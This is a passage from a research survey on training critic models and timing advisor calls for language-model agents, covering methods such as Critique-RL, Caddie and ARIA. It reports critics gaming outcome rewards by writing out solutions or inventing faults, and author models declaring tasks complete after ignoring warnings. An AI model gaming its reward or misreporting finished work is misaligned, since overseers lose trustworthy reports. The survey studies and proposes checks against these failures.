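| Source of feedback | Accuracy after revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| Self-review | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Raw test results | 9.0% | 2.6% | 17% |
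| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.8% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Critic trained on examples only | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.2% | 8.8% | 11% |

Training on examples made the critic criticize too readily. Reinforcement learning corrected that, cutting the break rate from 38% to 11% while raising the fix rate a little. The trained critic did as well without running the program as the untrained model did when given the test results. The break rates are based on few programs, though, because fewer than 8% were correct to begin with.

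That low starting accuracy also makes the critic look better than a higher one would. With a fix rate of 5.1% and a break rate of 10.8%, the critic would lower the accuracy of any author model that started above about 32%. But these rates may differ with another author model. Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger model, and report a relative improvement of up to 23.5% on the same problems.

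### Judging and helping are different skills

Reinforcement learning, CTRL's second stage, barely improved the critic's judgement of whether a program was correct. The examples had raised its macro-averaged F1 on that task, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 61.2 to 68.6, and the second stage added only half a point. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critique-RL* that this is a general weakness of rewarding a critic only through the revision.

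They tried several such rewards on school arithmetic. When they rewarded a correct revision, or the improvement from the first answer to the second, the critic became too cautious. It stopped the author model from spoiling right answers but helped it fix few wrong ones. Another reward gave 1 for a wrong answer made right and only 0.2 for a right answer kept right. That critic helped fix more errors but put more right answers at risk.

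To see how the second failure arises, suppose half the answers are right, and urging a change would fix 30% of the wrong ones and break 50% of the right ones. Leaving every answer alone keeps accuracy at 50%, while urging changes to all of them lowers it to 40%. Yet the average reward is 0.10 for leaving them alone and 0.20 for urging changes. A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would do better than either policy, but none of the rewards taught it to do so. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer and worsened them on the other.

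Critique-RL therefore first trains the critic to judge answers. In stage one, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key, whatever the author model does next. In stage two, the main reward is for a correct revision, but the verdict still counts a fifth as much, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its stage-one behaviour.

On MATH, a test of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL's. The critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time under CTRL and 85.2% under Critique-RL. The improvement was smaller on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where the three scores were 63.4%, 65.0% and 65.8%. A critic trained only on examples reduced the AQuA score to 59.5%.

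The evidence that both stages are needed is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy was 48.6% with both stages, 47.6% without the first and 45.9% without the second. Xi and colleagues report the best results from each training run, so a one-point difference means little. On AQuA, dropping either stage lowered accuracy by two to three points. They also compared critique with simply taking more samples, which studies of revision often don't do. Voting over answers that had each been critiqued and revised beat voting over three times as many plain answers.

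### Critiques of work that has no answer key

Essays can't be checked with a test suite, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's preferences instead. The author model writes five revisions from each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the original in both orders. The critique's reward is the share of comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half.

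To compare rewarding a critique for its effects with rewarding it for looking good, they trained a second set of critics on the judge's preferences between pairs of critiques. Averaged over five critic models, the revisions won 71% of comparisons before training, 73% after training on preferred critiques and 81% after training on the results of revision. In mathematics, training on preferred critiques made four of the five critics less useful. A critique can evidently read well and still mislead the author model. The size of the advantage from training on revision results is less certain, because the test used the same kind of measure as that method's reward and the two methods used different training algorithms.

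Judging a critic only by the revision also has a weakness, because a capable author model may improve an essay on a second attempt whatever the critic wrote. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100. Qwen3-8B's first drafts averaged 72.33. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, and revising with a critique of a different piece added 0.55. A critique of the actual draft from their trained critic added 2.78, so nearly two points depended on the critique's comments on that draft.

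The method rewards a critique when it identifies a real weakness, the author model acts on the critique, and the targeted part of the work improves. A judge model reads the request, draft, critique and revision and gives one score from 1 to 10. Critics trained only on the quality of the revision added 2.11 points, and those trained only on the quality of the critique added 1.90. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, added 1.49 when the researchers only prompted it to act as critic.

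That last result fits a more general finding in the paper. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the author model's revisions hardly improved on average. When they gave the same critiques to a larger author model, it followed them more closely and its revisions improved more. Sound advice may still be too abstract for the model that has to follow it.

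It therefore helps to train the critic with the author model whose work it will critique. The researchers trained three critics from the same starting point, each with a different author model, and used their critiques to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. Training on these examples improved Qwen3-8B by 3.63 points when the critic had been trained with Qwen3-8B itself, 2.75 points when it had been trained with Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 points when it had been trained with Llama 3.2 3B. Alternating updates between the critic and the author model raised the final score from 75.96 to 76.72.

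Model judges supply both the reward and most of the scores in this work. As a check on the reward, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of revisions and picked the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts, but the two models could agree because they favor the same kind of prose. The human evidence covers 50 prompts, on which people preferred the author model trained with the new critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7, with 7 ties.

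### Caddie: advice in the middle of a task

The critics described so far comment on finished work. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps and use tools, and they may need help much earlier. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent during the task. It needs no labels for individual steps, only a way to tell whether the agent succeeded.

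Training repeats the following steps:

1. The author model starts a task, and the system pauses it at a random point. For questions that require searching, the pause comes somewhere in the first ten steps.
2. The critic reads everything that has happened so far and writes 16 critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The system restarts the task from the same point 16 times, adding a different critique each time, and the author model continues to the end.
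4. A critique earns 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A critique in the wrong format earns −1 without being tried.
5. The training algorithm updates the critic but leaves the author model's parameters unchanged.

The algorithm uses each critique's reward relative to the rewards of the others written at the same point. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are four critiques, the author model continues four times from each, and each critique's reward is the fraction of those attempts that succeed. If the rewards are 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the average is 0.50 and the differences from it are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. The average squared difference is 0.03125, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.177. Dividing by that gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first critique more likely and the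 last less likely, while the middle two have no effect on the update.

Every critique in the group starts from the same point, so an easy task doesn't make all of them look good. If they all get the same reward, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, and the algorithm discards the group. In the main experiments, each critique got only one continuation. If 4 of the 16 continuations succeeded, their critiques would each receive +1.73 and the rest −0.58. A single continuation is a noisy test because good advice can be followed by an unlucky failure, but using five per critique led to similar final performance.

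The comparison doesn't show whether any of the critiques was better than saying nothing. If the author model in the example would have succeeded 80% of the time without advice, all four critiques lowered its success rate, yet the first still receives +1.41. Polezhaev and colleagues tried subtracting the success rate without advice instead, which would make all four values negative. The critic trained this way improved quickly but later fell behind. They suggest that once most critiques are better than no advice, this reward reinforces even the weaker ones. They compared the two rewards on only 20 validation tasks, so it's still unclear which is better.

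The main tests used MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The critic and the author model were both Qwen3-4B, a small model. In all the main comparisons, the author model decided when to call the critic.

| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, searching Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
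| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

Success more than doubled in all three settings. The standard errors are roughly 2 to 3.5 points, so noise is very unlikely to explain the gains over having no critic, but it could explain the small critic's lead over Kimi K3 on Wikipedia. Kimi K3 is much larger, but unlike the small critic, it wasn't trained on these tasks.

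The same kind of training can also be applied to the author model. Training Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue with supplied passages raised its success to 49.7% without any critic, slightly more than Caddie achieved. Adding a new critic trained with this improved author model raised success further, to 63.6%, while adding the old critic, trained with the original author model, raised it only to 51.7%. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a critic should fit its author model. With Wikipedia searches, however, the old critic did about as well as the new one, though the new critic had trained only with supplied passages.

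### Transfer and harmful advice

A small critic would be especially useful if its comments helped larger models that are too expensive to train or that the developer can't modify. Polezhaev and colleagues paired their MuSiQue critics with three author models they hadn't used in training.

| Author model | No critic | Prompted Kimi K3 critic | Caddie critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Passages supplied* | | | |
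| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| *Searching Wikipedia* | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.9% | 20.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 18.8% | 26.3% |

The trained critic raised each model's success by 9 to 13 points with supplied passages, but only Kimi K3 gained appreciably with Wikipedia searches. When Kimi K3 advised itself, its success fell by 8 points on the supplied passages. Its advice also lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success in both settings. A strong model not trained as a critic can therefore be a poor adviser.

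Some of the trained critic's benefit may come from teaching larger models to cope with the test. Without a critic, Kimi K3 scored below Qwen3.8-27B, which is surprising for such a capable model. The test limited the conversation to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) and accepted only answers that matched the reference almost exactly, so a model could fail by searching too long or by wording its answer differently. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions, Qwen3.8-27B gained most from advice to stop searching and answer with the evidence it had. A critic can give this useful advice without understanding the question better than the author model does.

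The critics had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. The critic trained with Wikipedia searches raised average success on DeepDive and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.8-27B. Some of these gains were small, such as Qwen3.8-27B's rise from 74.4% to 78.1% on the airline tasks, which was six more successes in 160 attempts at 20 tasks. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%. A prompted Kimi K3 critic gave the best result on the shop tasks, raising success from 50.3% to 59.7%, but it lowered success on the airline tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%.

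In two cases, a prompted critic led the author model away from correct information it had already found. In the first, a customer wanted a refund for a damaged bicycle on the card used to buy it. The author model had found that card, a Mastercard, but the critic told it to refund a Visa card instead, and the return failed. In the second, a research task, the author model had found the correct title of a paper. The critic told it to investigate an author's university connections, and the model used up its remaining budget without giving a valid answer.

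### Invented faults

The Visa card and the needless investigation both came from critics that objected to work that was going well. Training a critic on outcomes discourages such objections only when the author model acts on them and then fails. If the author model ignores an invented fault, or rereads its work and fixes a different, real fault, the critic can still receive full reward. Rewarding correct verdicts has a similar loophole, since a critic can rightly call a proof wrong but give a false reason.

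*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its method closes the loophole by checking the critic's findings as well as its verdict. A verifier looks for faults in a proof, and a second step, called meta-verification, checks the verifier's analysis. In the pen example from the start of this report, the verifier might object that 36 minus 7.20 isn't 29.80, and the meta-verifier would check whether the solution really makes that mistake. The paper reports that this largely reduced invented faults. The meta-verifier can make mistakes too, but checking one specific objection should usually be easier than searching a whole proof for faults.

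When no program can check a piece of writing, the person who wrote it can sometimes judge whether a criticism was fair. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used the public reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They counted a reviewer's comment as successful if the paper's authors agreed with it and promised to act on it, in a revision or in future work. They first trained Qwen3-8B on successful comments, then trained it to prefer valid comments to invalid ones, and good comments to versions they had deliberately made vaguer, less accurate or less supportive.

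The first stage alone doubled the model's precision from 6.9% to 13.8%. Precision here is the share of the model's comments that matched a successful point raised by more than one reviewer. GPT-5.2 scored 13.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 12.8%. The trained model was more selective than those larger models but found fewer of the shared points, 11.2% compared with 16.5% for GPT-5.2 and 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Comments that didn't match may still be valid, since a reviewer can be right about something nobody else noticed.

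The second stage lowered that precision to 9.3% but produced comments that researchers seemed more likely to accept. Another trained model, which was only moderately accurate, predicted that 14.7% of the comments would be successful, compared with 8.0% for the original model and 45.8% for GPT-5.2. In a small study, 13 researchers also rated the final model's comments on their own papers above the original model's. The training data are biased because people who want a conference to accept their paper have a reason to agree with its reviewers. They may have accepted some of the comments marked as successful just because that was easier than disputing them.

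### Critics that dictate the answer

A critic can also earn a high reward by doing the author model's work. When Polezhaev and colleagues applied their method to step-by-step mathematics, the critic began after a few hundred training steps to write out solutions for the author model to copy. The reward encourages this because a correct solution that the author model always copies earns 1, the highest possible reward, while a hint that leaves any chance of failure earns less on average. Wrong solutions earn 0 and become rarer. Over time, the critic learns to solve the problems itself instead of commenting on the author model's work.

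Success rates may keep rising when a critic starts supplying solutions instead of critiques, so they won't reveal the change. It causes problems later, when the critic meets a task it can't solve or a stronger author model that would have done better alone. The same incentive exists in CTRL and Critique-RL, because their critics also see the whole problem and could put a solution in the critique.

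Caddie's main defence against a critic that gives away the answer is to use tasks that the critic doesn't yet have the information to finish. A critic that has read only the first two search results can't state an answer that depends on the third. The critic's instructions also forbid it to answer the question or carry out the task. Neither defence always works. In one of the DeepDive examples, the trained critic told the author model to return a particular title as its final answer. The title was correct and already in the search results, but the critic had still chosen it. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that using tools doesn't by itself prevent this behaviour.

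Developers can check whether a critic is mainly supplying answers by giving it the same tasks to solve alone. If it succeeds about as often as the author model does with its help, they may have trained a solver. They can also remove any complete answers from the critiques and see how much of the improvement remains, or pair the critic with author models that are better at the task than it is. Caddie's critics improved the results of larger models on MuSiQue, which is some evidence that they learned to do more than supply answers, though critics trained on one kind of search sometimes made results worse on another.

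## Deciding when to consult

In the main tests of Caddie, the author model chose when to call the critic. This choice matters because each call costs money and takes time, and advice can spoil work that was going well, as it did in the bicycle refund. In this section, advisors are critics, usually stronger models, that the author model can consult while it works.

### What a consultation is worth

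Consulting is worthwhile when *q* − *p* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the author model's chance of success if it carries on alone, *q* is its chance if it consults first, and *c* is the cost of a call as a fraction of the value of a solved task. If a solved task is worth £5 and a call costs £0.50 in fees and delay, *c* is 0.10, so the model should consult only if doing so raises its chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

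Suppose each consultation costs a tenth of what a solved task is worth. If advice would raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.55, the author model should ask, because over 100 such tasks it would solve 15 more at a cost equal to the value of 10. If advice would only raise the chance from 0.70 to 0.74, the model should carry on alone, because asking would solve just 4 more tasks per 100 for the same cost.

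The gain from consulting is the number of tasks the advice improves minus the number it spoils. When a task allows only a few calls, making one now not only costs money but also leaves one fewer for later, when it might do more good.

Low confidence is a poor trigger for consulting because it suggests that the author model is unlikely to succeed alone without showing that an advisor would improve its chances. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem gains nothing from an advisor that can't solve it either. Another model may be 90% sure that it has finished when it has misread the request, a mistake an advisor would notice at once.

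*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) compared the two kinds of trigger in BabyAI, a simple simulated world where an agent learning to find objects could ask a small language model what to do next. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain asked at almost every step and did worse than one that never asked. The researchers' own method predicted the replies the model might give and what the agent would do after each, and called the model only if the predicted benefit, less a margin for error, exceeded the price of the call.

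That method made about 80 calls over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for always asking, and improved results slightly on one of two tasks. But making the same number of calls early on, without predicting anything, worked just as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking rarely than for predicting when to ask.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) announced a tool that lets the author model choose when to consult. A cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out the whole task and calls the more capable Opus when it needs guidance. This reverses a common arrangement in which a large model delegates parts of the work to smaller ones.

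According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the author model signals that it wants advice without writing a question. The server then sends the advisor the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, tool results and whatever the author model has written so far. The author model therefore can't leave out the part it got wrong. The advisor can't use tools or address the user. It returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens, and the author model resumes work.

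For coding, Anthropic recommends two or three calls to the advisor per task. The author model should make the first after looking at the relevant files but before it writes anything or settles on an interpretation. It should make another when it believes it has finished, after saving its work in case the session ends during the call. It should also ask when errors keep recurring or when it is thinking of changing its approach. If the advice contradicts evidence it has already found, Anthropic suggests calling once more to raise the conflict with the advisor.

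The published benchmark results are Anthropic's own. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone used extended thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and followed a special prompt for coding, so some of the saving may have come from turning off thinking.

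The comparison for Haiku 4.5 is cleaner because thinking was off in both runs. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. With the advisor, it still scored 29% lower than Sonnet, but it cost 85% less per task.

Anthropic found that author models tend to call the advisor too rarely on coding tasks unless the instructions tell them when to call. A short reminder, sent if the model hadn't called the advisor by its second turn, raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's, and slightly lowered Opus's.

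A reminder can also come too early. On tasks where the author model would normally have made its first call at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had little to read and the early call replaced a better one. A stricter instruction, which required a call before the first change to any file, raised Haiku's pass rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its score on web research by about 4 points.

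Consulting an advisor costs less when its advice is shorter. On a hard reasoning test, a limit of 2,048 tokens per call cut the advisor's output to about a seventh with no detectable loss of accuracy, but with 40 problems per setting, only a large loss would have been detectable.

### How ARIA learns when to ask

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) present ARIA, a system in which a small controller, rather than the author model, decides when to consult the advisor. The controller learns when advice is worth seeking, while both language models stay unchanged. In their tests, the author model was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.

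ARIA runs inside Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrator, itself a language model, issues instructions one step at a time. The controller chooses between staying silent and consulting at three kinds of contact point:

- before the orchestrator issues the next instruction;
- when progress has stalled and the orchestrator is about to make a new plan;
- just before the system delivers its final answer.

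If the controller consults the advisor, the advisor reads the task and everything done so far, then recommends next steps, but it can't act itself. If the advisor finds a fault just before delivery, the author model gets one more round of revision. The controller can consult the advisor at most four times per task.

The controller doesn't read the work. It sees only three facts about each contact point:

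- **Position:** the first contact point, the second or third, a later one, or final delivery.
- **Latest result:** no output yet, output without an error, or output with an error.
- **Earlier advice:** whether the advisor has already contributed to this task.

Four positions, three kinds of result and two histories combine into 24 states. An output without an error may still be wrong, as when a program runs but does the wrong thing.

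ARIA scores each completed task by its success, less a charge for every consultation:

return = success − λ × (*c̄*/Δ) × number of consultations

A solved task scores 1 and a failed task scores 0. The average cost of one consultation is *c̄*, and Δ is the average cost per task of consulting at every contact point. The setting λ is roughly the penalty for consulting at every contact point, measured in solved tasks. The main experiments used λ = 0.10. On the programming tasks, *c̄* was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166, so the penalty for each call was about 0.03 of a solved task (0.10 × 0.049 / 0.166). With that penalty, even advice that raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.74 is worth having.

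The controller learns from a completed task by scoring each of its decisions. The score is the task's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus a penalty of 0.03 for each consultation made at that decision or later. Suppose the controller stayed silent, consulted, stayed silent and consulted again, and the task succeeded. The first two decisions each score 0.94, because both penalties apply to them, and the last two each score 0.97, because only the second penalty applies. If the task had failed, the scores would have been −0.06 for the first two and −0.03 for the last two.

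For each state, the controller keeps one average for consulting and another for staying silent. After training, it takes the action with the higher average and stays silent if they are equal. During training, it sometimes acts at random, 40% of the time at first and 10% later, to gather evidence about both actions. Training took about 150 practice runs for each kind of work.

### What better timing achieved

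The researchers tested ARIA on fixing problems in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), varied command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), and simulated customer service for a telecoms company (τ²-bench). They compared it with several other ways of timing the advice, each limited to four calls. These included asking for advice at fixed moments based on Anthropic's recommendations.

| Timing of advice | SWE-bench success | Calls per task | Cost of 50 tasks | Terminal-Bench success | Telecoms success |
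|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 18.0% | 0 | $11.48 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Random | 28.0% | 2.53 | $17.33 | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Orchestrator's own choice | 29.3% | 0.41 | $15.77 | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Every contact point | 34.0% | up to 4 | $21.39 | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| Fixed moments | 41.3% | 2.75 | $21.50 | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| ARIA | 48.0% | 2.78 | $22.09 | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor does all the work | 62.0% | – | $45.90 | 51.3% | 98.3% |

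*The calls and costs are for SWE-bench.*

On SWE-bench, ARIA closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger one throughout. Consulting at random times used almost as many calls but scored 20 points lower, so the timing made a large difference. When the orchestrator chose the timing itself, it made only 0.41 requests for advice per task, 77% of them in the last third of the work.

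The test sets were small, with 50 tasks each for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench and 40 for customer service, and the researchers ran each set three times. The 20-point lead over random timing, or ten tasks, is unlikely to be luck, but the lead over fixed moments, about three tasks, might be luck. On Terminal-Bench, ARIA only tied with fixed moments and led random timing by two tasks, less than its variation from run to run. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that learned timing helps most when similar decisions recur across tasks, and the Terminal-Bench tasks have less in common.

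More than half of ARIA's calls on SWE-bench came just before the author model submitted its work. All three trained controllers consulted at that point whenever the latest output was free of errors. Triggers based on error messages or low confidence might not have prompted a call then, because the model was ready to submit.

The random choices during training make it possible to estimate directly how much those calls helped. When the author model had received no earlier advice and its latest output was clean, consulting before delivery raised the chance of success by an estimated 0.54. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.85, but even its lower end is five times the penalty for a call.

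This probably also explains why asking at every contact point did so poorly. SWE-bench tasks averaged between five and six contact points, so that schedule often used up its four calls before reaching delivery. With a limit of ten calls, it solved 54.7% of the tasks, more than ARIA, and cost $27.81. So part of ARIA's advantage came from saving a call for the end, which a simple rule could also do. On the customer-service tasks, however, raising the limit to ten lowered the success rate.

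ARIA adapted less well to a higher penalty for asking. Sowietzki and colleagues recalculated the controller's averages from the same practice runs with λ at 0.35, which deducts about 0.10 of a solved task for each call. The new controller asked 2.03 times per task and solved 34.0% of them. After the deductions, it returned 0.13 per task, while never asking would have returned 0.18. The difference amounts to only two or three tasks in 50, but there is reason to expect it. The practice tasks excluded any that neither model had solved in earlier trials, so advice probably looked more valuable in practice than it was in the test.

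### Advice that the author model ignored

Consulting at the right time doesn't help if the author model doesn't use the advice. A language model judged ignored advice to be the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench. That model was from the same family as the advisor, which might have biased it towards blaming the author model. When people checked 40 failures from several of the systems, they agreed with its judgement on 35, but on only 7 of the 10 from ARIA. In every case they examined where the advisor's last message had warned that the work was off track, the author model had received the relevant advice, made no correction and declared the task complete.

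Ignored advice accounted for 16% of failures with random timing and 71% when the system asked at every contact point with a limit of ten. This share can rise even if good timing doesn't make a model more likely to ignore advice, because advice prevents other kinds of failure and a system that asks more often has more advice to ignore. The rate of ignored advice also depends on the task. Before delivery on SWE-bench, the author model ignored the advice 36% to 40% of the time, but on the customer-service tasks the rate stayed below 7%.

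Asking for advice is less valuable when the author model sometimes ignores it. If following the advice would raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.55, but the author model follows it only 60% of the time, the expected gain falls from 0.15 to 0.09. If a call must add at least 0.10 to be worthwhile, this one no longer is. ARIA's averages already account for this because they include the outcome of every call, whether or not the author model used the advice. If the author model became better at using advice, the controller would need new practice runs to learn that asking had become more valuable.

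### Training the author model to ask

Kon and colleagues introduced SWE-Protégé in 2026. Sowietzki and colleagues describe it as training a small programming model to recognise when it needs an expert's help and to act on the guidance it gets. ARIA's controller can affect only the first of these.

A trained author model can also base its decision about whether to consult on the content of the work, whereas ARIA treats a delicate design choice and a routine edit as the same state if they come at the same stage and follow the same kind of output. But developers often can't train a commercial model, and they would have to repeat the training whenever they replaced the author model. ARIA works with models that developers can call but not train. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much the extra training helps.

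### Learning which advisors to trust

ARIA has one advisor and learns when to call it. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) uses several advisors of uneven quality and learns how far to trust each one on different kinds of question. Each time the system finds out whether an answer was right, it updates its estimates of how reliable the advisors and the author model are. These estimates depend on the answer's source and content and on the kind of question, and they determine how much attention the author model gives each advisor.

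BaRe-Mem then decides whether to use the advice at all. Let *T* be the estimated chance that the most reliable advisor is right, *g* the author model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, *p* its accuracy alone, and *d* the amount by which bad advice lowers that accuracy. The expected gain is

*T*(*g* − *p*) − (1 − *T*)*d*

Suppose *T* is 0.5, *g* is 0.90 and *d* is 0.20. If the author model would be right 60% of the time alone, the expected gain is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so it should use the advice. At 80%, the expected gain is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so it should rely on its own answer.

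To test this, Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On a set of harder questions, Qwen3-14B alone was right 66.5% of the time. Reading all the advice raised its accuracy to 69.8% with none of the answers replaced, but lowered it to 50.6% with all of them replaced. With BaRe-Mem, its accuracy in those two cases was 76.1% and 68.6%, and the share of questions on which it used the advice fell from 90% to 21%. Checking fewer than 1% of the answers, about 170 in all, gave BaRe-Mem enough feedback to produce a clear improvement.

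However, BaRe-Mem doesn't save any calls in this test. It uses the content of the advisors' answers to decide whether they are worth reading, so the advisors must answer first. Its rule also includes no penalty for asking. Shihab and colleagues point out that a method meant to save calls has to estimate the value of a reply before requesting it. In a separate experiment, BaRe-Mem did choose in advance which of several models should get each part of a research question, and it completed more of the tasks than a system that chose by counting past successes. Both uses require access to the author model's internal workings, which rules out most commercial models.

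### Fixed, self-chosen or learned timing

A fixed schedule needs no training data, and its behavior is easy to predict. It more than doubled the success rate on SWE-bench, matched ARIA on Terminal-Bench and matched the predictive method in BabyAI. It does badly when the chosen moments don't suit the work. The schedule based on Anthropic's advice solved slightly fewer customer-service tasks than random timing did. ARIA made most of its calls on those tasks in the middle of the conversation.

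Letting the author model choose when to consult makes sense when the need for advice depends on details that can't be predicted when setting a schedule, such as two documents that contradict each other. It can also save money. On the customer-service tasks, the orchestrator reached 87.5% success for $6.16 when it made this choice itself, while ARIA reached 93.3% for $7.77. But both the Gemini system and Anthropic's models asked for advice too rarely on programming tasks, so the instructions should specify when the model is expected to ask.

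Learned timing suits repetitive work whose results a program can check, provided the developer can afford the practice runs. For other work, a reasonable starting point is one call after the author model has looked into the task and another before it delivers the result. The system should reserve the last call so earlier requests can't use it up, and the author model should be free to ask for more help when it gets stuck.

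Developers should also test whether it is better to give the stronger model the whole job. On SWE-bench, it solved seven more of the 50 tasks than ARIA did and cost $23.81 more, or about $3.40 for each additional task solved. Giving it the whole job was the better choice for anyone who values a working fix at more than about $3.40.

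## Weighing a critique: when to change an answer and when to keep it

In the ARIA experiments, the author model ignored more than a third of the advice it received just before delivering its programming work. Ignoring advice isn't always a mistake, because an adviser can be wrong and the work may already be right. How much a model should change its answer depends on how sure it was beforehand and how well the critic tells right answers from wrong ones.

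### How far an objection should move a model

Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer, and its critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. In 100 such cases, 70 answers are right and the critic objects to 21 of them. The other 30 are wrong and it objects to 24. That makes 45 objections, 21 of them to right answers, so after an objection the model should be about 47% sure. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

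P(right | objection) = (0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.47

The lack of an objection is also evidence. The critic would accept 49 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so when it doesn't object, the model should put the probability that its answer is right at about 89%.

Suppose the critic objects to 90% of all answers, right or wrong. It catches nearly every error, but in 100 answers, 63 of its 90 objections are to right ones, so the model should still be 70% sure after an objection. A user who replies "are you sure?" to everything is this kind of critic. Repeating an objection also adds no evidence. But if a second critic with the same record as the first reached the same objection independently, that would lower the model's confidence from 47% to about 25%.

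A model that becomes less sure of its answer should change it only if another answer is now more likely. If there are only two options, a model that is 47% sure should switch. If there are four, its first answer may still be the most likely, since the other three share the remaining 53%. When the model can check an objection itself, doing so is better than relying on the critic's record. In the pen example, redoing the subtraction shows whether the critic is right. The calculation is most useful for objections the model can't check, provided someone has measured how often the critic objects to right answers and to wrong ones.

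### Keeping an error despite good feedback

Models often keep their errors even when the feedback is nearly ideal, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Feedback Friction* (2025). They tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on nine tasks. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and for some tasks a worked solution, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. A filter masked the answer if it slipped through. The model then reviewed all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them before trying again, for up to ten rounds.

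Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

Explanations did help. With them, Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME was 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without. But GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would have answered every question correctly by its fourth attempt. On multiple-choice tests, the models often repeated one or two options that had already been rejected.

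OpenAI's o4-mini classified the remaining errors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on four of the tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. The highest percentages are based on few errors, though, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

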